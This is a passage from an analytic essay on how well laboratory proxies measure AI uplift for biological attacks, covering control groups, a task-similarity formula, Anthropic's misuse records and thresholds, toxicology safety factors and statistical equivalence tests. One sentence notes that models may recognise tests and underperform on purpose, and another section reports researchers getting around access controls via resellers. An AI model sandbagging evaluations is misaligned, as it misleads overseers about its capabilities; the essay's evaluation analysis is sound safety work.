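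The existing studies are a poor basis for judging how far a laboratory proxy is from a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, four of them without a sample size. Two of the nine asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first found an uplift ratio of 2.1 and the second found 1.5. The details of the two studies may have differed, but this gap of 0.6 for the same model is larger than the gap of 0.2 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Sonnet 4, which scored 1.7 in the second study.

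An attacker may also have a different model from the one studied, such as an open-weight model that someone has trained further on biology. Models can recognise that they are being tested and may underperform on purpose, which weakens any score as evidence.

### The control group

In most biological uplift studies, the control group can use the ordinary internet. But search engines now include AI, and AI-written text has spread across the web, so these participants may get help from AI without looking for it. McCaslin and colleagues report that some researchers try to reproduce the online resources of 2023, which can mean blocking certain search engines and websites.

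Bonuses meant to make participants work as hard as an attacker also give the control group more reason to use a chatbot secretly. One remedy that Paskov and colleagues collected is an amnesty after the study, which lets participants admit to breaking the rules without losing money so that researchers can exclude their data.

The right control group depends on the question. Suppose that 5 per cent of people can complete a task without AI, 10 per cent with an AI-assisted search engine and 20 per cent with a new model. The uplift ratio is 4 against the first group and 2 against the second. The ratio of 2 is the better guide to what releasing this model would add. The ratio of 4 shows how much AI as a whole has raised people's abilities, which matters more to a government planning its defences.

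If every developer compares its new model only with what is already available, the total increase in success can become large without any single study showing it. Ten releases that each raise success by a quarter would together multiply it by more than nine. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, and McCaslin and colleagues similarly warn against judging models only against other models. Reflection AI's trial of Beam is open to this objection because its comparison group used another AI model.

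### Measuring the similarity between tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed a way to test proxy tasks instead of relying on judgement. Experts would rate every task on the same features, and those ratings would place each task in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on nearby tasks, and would trust a proxy for a dangerous task only if it had predicted uplift on nearby tasks well.

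The paper's example uses 18 features in four groups: the kind of thinking a task needs, the fields of knowledge, the resources, and the risk. The risk features are how easily others could detect the activity, whether its effects are reversible, how large they could become and how soon they would follow. If vᵢₖ is task i's rating on feature k, and wₖ is the weight given to that feature, the similarity between tasks i and j is

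S = Σ wₖvᵢₖvⱼₖ / [(Σ wₖvᵢₖ)(Σ wₖvⱼₖ)].

A logistic curve, the same shape that engineers use for injury risk, then turns similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S)).

In the worked example, the proxy task is designing a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is writing a plan for acquiring dual-use biological materials. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the constants, 0.75 and 1.59, only for illustration. With those constants, a proxy with no similarity to its target would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid, so the 88 per cent figure is not evidence that this proxy, or any other, is valid.

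The paper acknowledges that other details need work. The similarity formula does not give a task a similarity of 1 with itself. With equal weights that add up to 1, the proxy in the example scores 1.22. The standard for validity also differs between the main text and the appendix. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in uplift on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, although it explains only about 6 per cent of the variation.

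The basic idea is still good, because nobody has shown how well uplift on one harmless biology task predicts uplift on another. If the predictions failed even between similar tasks, evaluators would have a strong reason to distrust proxies in general. The work would require many measurements, since researchers would have to measure uplift on both tasks with several models to calculate the correlation for a single pair. That is feasible for short written tasks, but it would be slow in a laboratory.

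Success on the proxy would be harder to interpret than failure. In the worked example, the proxy and the target differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 features that describe thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on each of the four risk features. Any harmless proxy will show some gap on the risk features, because they separate a harmless task from a dangerous one.

Every task that researchers may safely use to check the method is therefore on the harmless side of that gap. An attacker, for example, has to work in secret and cannot ask colleagues for help or order supplies openly. A model might help such a person more than it helps a student in a supervised laboratory, because it replaces the missing colleagues, or less, because it cannot remove the main obstacles. In either case, results on harmless tasks could all predict one another perfectly. Khosrowi's bed net example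 raises the same difficulty, because there are no data on what nets would do in a region where nobody has ever had one.

The protocol that Vaccaro and colleagues set out calls for measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target task. This is possible in their example because the target is a written plan, and developers already test models on similar plans. But a written plan is itself a proxy for an attack, and nobody could measure uplift on a real attack.

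### What recorded misuse can show

AI companies can see some of what people do with their models, and their records are the closest thing to field data on AI and biological attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse. The biology section describes five cases. In a separate review of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harmful use.

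The five cases are relevant to two of the gaps between proxy and attack: who uses the model and which model they use. The people involved were working scientists, whereas the largest laboratory trial tested novices. The model was not always the one that evaluators worry about most. In one case, safeguards had confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and in another, a reselling service sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A test of one developer's best model with its safeguards removed does not match either situation.

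Anthropic takes these cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get around its access controls. The cases are not known to be attempted attacks, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse. Nor do they show that attackers are usually experts, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and its 30-day review looked specifically at state institutions, where most of the researchers have scientific training.

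Researchers cannot calculate a rate of misuse from these records either, because they don't know how many people used the models for biology or how many cases the company missed. A fatal car crash produces a police report whatever the car's safety rating, but misuse of a model enters a company's records only if the company notices it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer. Anthropic also withheld the institutions, the countries and many scientific details, partly to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check its judgements.

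The report also has no comparison group. Anthropic's investigators estimated how much Claude had helped by reading the conversations and judging what the user could have done without it. In the case involving the weakest models, they thought the help was mainly clerical, which matched the company's understanding of what those models could do. This comparison between test results and real use is weak because the company made both judgements and knew what to expect from the models.

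Records of misuse are more useful where harm has occurred. The cyber section of the same report describes intrusions in which people used Claude and stole data from real organisations. Evaluators can check whether models that score higher on cyber tests are also used in more damaging intrusions, although they would still have to separate the model's contribution from the attacker's skill. The biology cases include no attack, so evaluators can use them to correct assumptions about who uses the models and for what, but not to learn how dangerous a model with a given test score is.

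## How should a decision rest on a surrogate that is only partly validated?

Nobody has fully validated any of these surrogates, but regulators still have to set limits for food additives and cars, and AI developers have to decide how to release a model. Toxicologists and car safety regulators have long had rules for turning a doubtful measurement into a limit, while AI developers rely much more on judgement.

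### Dividing by a hundred

To set a limit for a chemical in food, toxicologists usually start from the highest dose at which they saw no harm in animals. They divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again in case some people are more sensitive than others. For the sweetener aspartame, rats showed no harm at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so an international committee of food safety experts set the acceptable daily intake at

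4,000 / (10 × 10) = 40 mg per kilogram.

For a person weighing 70 kg, that is 2,800 mg a day, or 9 to 14 cans of a diet drink containing 200 to 300 mg each.

Two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, based largely on judgement. Later evidence gives some support to the two factors of 10 that make it up. In 1966 Emil Freireich and colleagues compared the highest tolerable doses of 18 cancer drugs in patients and animals. Per kilogram of body weight, people typically tolerated about a seventh as much as rats, a twelfth as much as mice and half as much as dogs. Most of this difference reflects body size, since small animals clear drugs faster. A factor of 10 therefore roughly covers the ordinary difference between rodents and people, but leaves little margin for a chemical to which people are unusually sensitive.

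In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each default factor of 10 into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and one for how the tissues respond to it. In the version the World Health Organization adopted, the factor for differences between species is 4 × 2.5 and the factor for differences among people is about 3.2 × 3.2. Toxicologists can then replace a default part with a value based on data. If they showed that people and rats clear a chemical equally fast, the 4 would become 1 and the total factor would drop from 100 to 25. Data can also justify a larger factor. A factor of 3.2 covers how most healthy adults clear a drug, but it can be too small for newborns or for people who inherit a slow form of an enzyme. Since 1996, US law has required a further factor of 10 for pesticides in food to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller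 one is safe.

A safety factor does not protect people from a harm that the test animal cannot suffer, as the trials of TGN1412 and fialuridine showed. For most chemicals, a factor of 100 is probably cautious, because the full factor would be needed only if people were much more sensitive than the animals and some people were much more sensitive than others.

The starting dose is also uncertain, because a small study can miss real harm. If a dose harms one animal in ten, an experiment on ten animals has a 35 per cent chance of showing no harm. A small study therefore tends to produce a higher limit than a large one, which rewards weak experiments. Many regulators now prefer a benchmark dose. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results at every dose, estimate the dose that would harm a small fixed share of animals, such as 10 per cent, and start from the lower end of that estimate's confidence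 interval. With this method, a small study usually leads to a stricter limit.

### A car limit that stands for a risk

Car regulators set limits that leave the risk of injury well above zero. The US limit of 63 mm for chest deflection corresponds to a 33 per cent risk of serious chest injury on the risk curve that Eppinger and colleagues fitted for NHTSA.

A one-in-three risk of serious injury would be unacceptable in a food additive limit, but a crash-test limit applies to a different situation. People may eat an additive every day, and the regulator can refuse to allow it. A crash as severe as the test is rare, and when one happens, something has to stop the driver's body. The crash-test limit sets only the minimum performance a car must meet to be sold, and star ratings give manufacturers a reason to exceed it.

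The 33 per cent figure is partly a judgement, because it depends on the correction that Eppinger and colleagues chose for the difference between donated bodies and living drivers. An error in it matters less if the dummy ranks restraints correctly, because a limit that misstates the risk would still keep the worst cars off the market. The field studies of chest deflection cast doubt on that ranking, but regulators can also use them to check it and change the rule.

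### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers have no curve for converting a test score into a probability of harm, so they set thresholds by describing what a dangerous model would let people do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could develop a new weapon with its help instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

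The baseline for the novel-weapons threshold is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline does not move as models improve, which partly answers the "boiling frog" objection that comparing each model with the previous one can miss a large increase in risk built up through small steps.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon. It added protections because it could no longer confidently rule this out. Under such a rule, uncertain evidence leads to more caution. Anthropic has kept to this rule for known weapons. It writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, but it treats the model as if it does.

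A cautious decision protects people only if the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's August 2026 disclosure that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on models. An automated search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

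Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons because of four weaknesses. The model rarely produced original ideas, built on the user's framing instead of challenging it, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave unhedged estimates and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Better prompting reduced some of these problems, but the lack of original ideas remained.

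These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist. But the red-team testers mostly used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. If so, the exercise understated what the released model can do. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

The company also restricted more kinds of biology research on Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models. Its policy calls for much the same restriction once a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The company therefore took some of the precautions meant for such a model, even though it concluded that the evidence did not require them.

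### Should the deciding result be fixed in advance?

Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but objected that the judgement rests on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Mowshowitz agreed with the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, but objected that the scores had gone up without triggering anything and that Anthropic had not said how high they would have had to go. He describes such assessments as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", although he thinks the decisions are usually good.

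Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast for its policy to specify in detail which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and that its most accurate tests kept changing. Developers must now use all the evidence to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold.

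The same revision removed the earlier policy's sixfold buffer between the model under test and the threshold, which was the closest thing AI testing had to a safety factor. Anthropic decided that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to know how large the buffer should be. Toxicology was not mature enough for that in 1954 either. Lehman and Fitzhugh's factor of 100 was still useful before anyone had good evidence for it, because it stopped regulators from choosing a new margin for each chemical after seeing the results.

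Anthropic's answer is a good argument against letting one fixed score decide everything, but a weaker one against naming, before each round of testing, some results that would change the company's conclusion. The company already names such results for its automated tests. In the RNA design task, for example, it counts a result as notable if the model's average beats the 75th percentile of human participants. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, however, it gives no such threshold for the expert ratings and does not say how it combines the separate results into a verdict.

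The wording of a threshold can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", partly because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups. A few months later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift such groups, and called its verdict on the novel-weapons threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

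Anthropic had changed the threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web, the old version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers only those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat more closely, and replacing an expert is a clearer criterion than significant help. But by the company's description, Mythos 5 would probably have met the old threshold.

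Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. More generally, he expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to add safeguards if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He would let a company relax its rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when a release is pending. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not.

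*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* traces part of the problem to how developers define the thresholds. It argues that concluding a model has crossed a threshold requires evidence about the whole path to a weapon, which nobody may ethically collect, whereas one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. This biases the verdict towards "not crossed" even if everyone acts in good faith. The paper proposes a series of earlier warning levels, each tied to something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much of the model's work they have to correct. The developer would commit in advance to the safeguards that each level triggers.

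Nobody knows how much risk any such level would represent, so the first levels would be as arbitrary as the factor of 100. They would still make an awkward result harder to explain away. The main danger is that a badly chosen level would trigger costly restrictions on a harmless model, which would give developers the same reason to rewrite the level.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

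How strong the evidence should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous model without safeguards) and F the cost of a false alarm (restricting a harmless one). If safeguards would prevent the harm, adding them is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger passes 1 per cent. This is the reasoning behind acting when a risk can't be ruled out. But the developer still has to estimate that probability, which is the number a partly validated surrogate leaves most uncertain.

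Standard statistical tests have the opposite priority, because they assume that the model makes no difference unless the data would be surprising under that assumption. A small study rarely produces such data, so it will usually find no significant difference even if the model is dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people and saw no evidence that Claude helped. The company rightly called this weak evidence either way. If developers could cite such a result as proof of safety, they could pass more easily by testing fewer people.

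Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests instead. Researchers first choose the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual form, called two one-sided tests, they set a bound on each side of no effect and claim equivalence only if the data reject effects beyond both. For safety, the upper bound is the important one, because a model that makes attackers less successful is not a safety concern.

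The Active Site trial shows how much the conclusion depends on the bound. Its main result was not significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial would pass if the bound were a ratio of 5, because the whole interval lies below it, but would fail if the bound were 2. The data are therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain on those tasks but poor evidence against a doubling. Researchers have to choose the bound before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that lies above the interval.

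Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. For the novices in that trial, this would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 33 per cent. A developer who adopted this bound could call a model safe even if it quadrupled the number of people who succeeded, so developers need a better reason than convenience for choosing it.

They also want studies to have at least 95 per cent power for the smallest effect of concern. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Many researchers accept 80 per cent, which means missing a real effect one time in five while allowing a false alarm only one time in 20. At 95 per cent power, both error rates are 5 per cent. Equal rates still imply that the two mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is far worse, the same argument would also support accepting more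 false alarms.

Detecting a small effect with high power takes many participants. Suppose that 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without a model, and researchers use a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. By the standard approximation, they need about 53 people in each group for 95 per cent power to detect a fivefold gain, fewer than the Active Site trial had. To detect a doubling, they need about 525 in each group, which in total is nearly seven times as many people as took part in that trial.

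The problem grows when a study measures many outcomes. If a model has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 20, so each outcome must be significant at the 0.25 per cent level. This reduces false alarms but can hide a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the correction, so that readers can see a warning that the stricter test would have removed.

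### The price of false alarms

All of these proposals lead to more alarms, some of which will be false. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes how Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

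Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Patients can now more easily ask about their lab results, and students about their coursework. The system still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some researchers in these fields can apply for access through a vetting programme.

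Even an accurate classifier will mostly block harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose that one biology request in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the blocked people were doing. A student who gets a slightly worse answer loses little. But if the restrictions slow work on a vaccine, the false alarms could lead to deaths too, and the ratio of 99 to 1 in the earlier calculation would be too high.

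Developers get much more evidence that their safeguards are too strict than that they have loosened them too far. Blocked users complain about false alarms almost at once, but developers may never hear about a miss, or may learn of it only after an attack. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but published no miss rate to compare with the 85 per cent.
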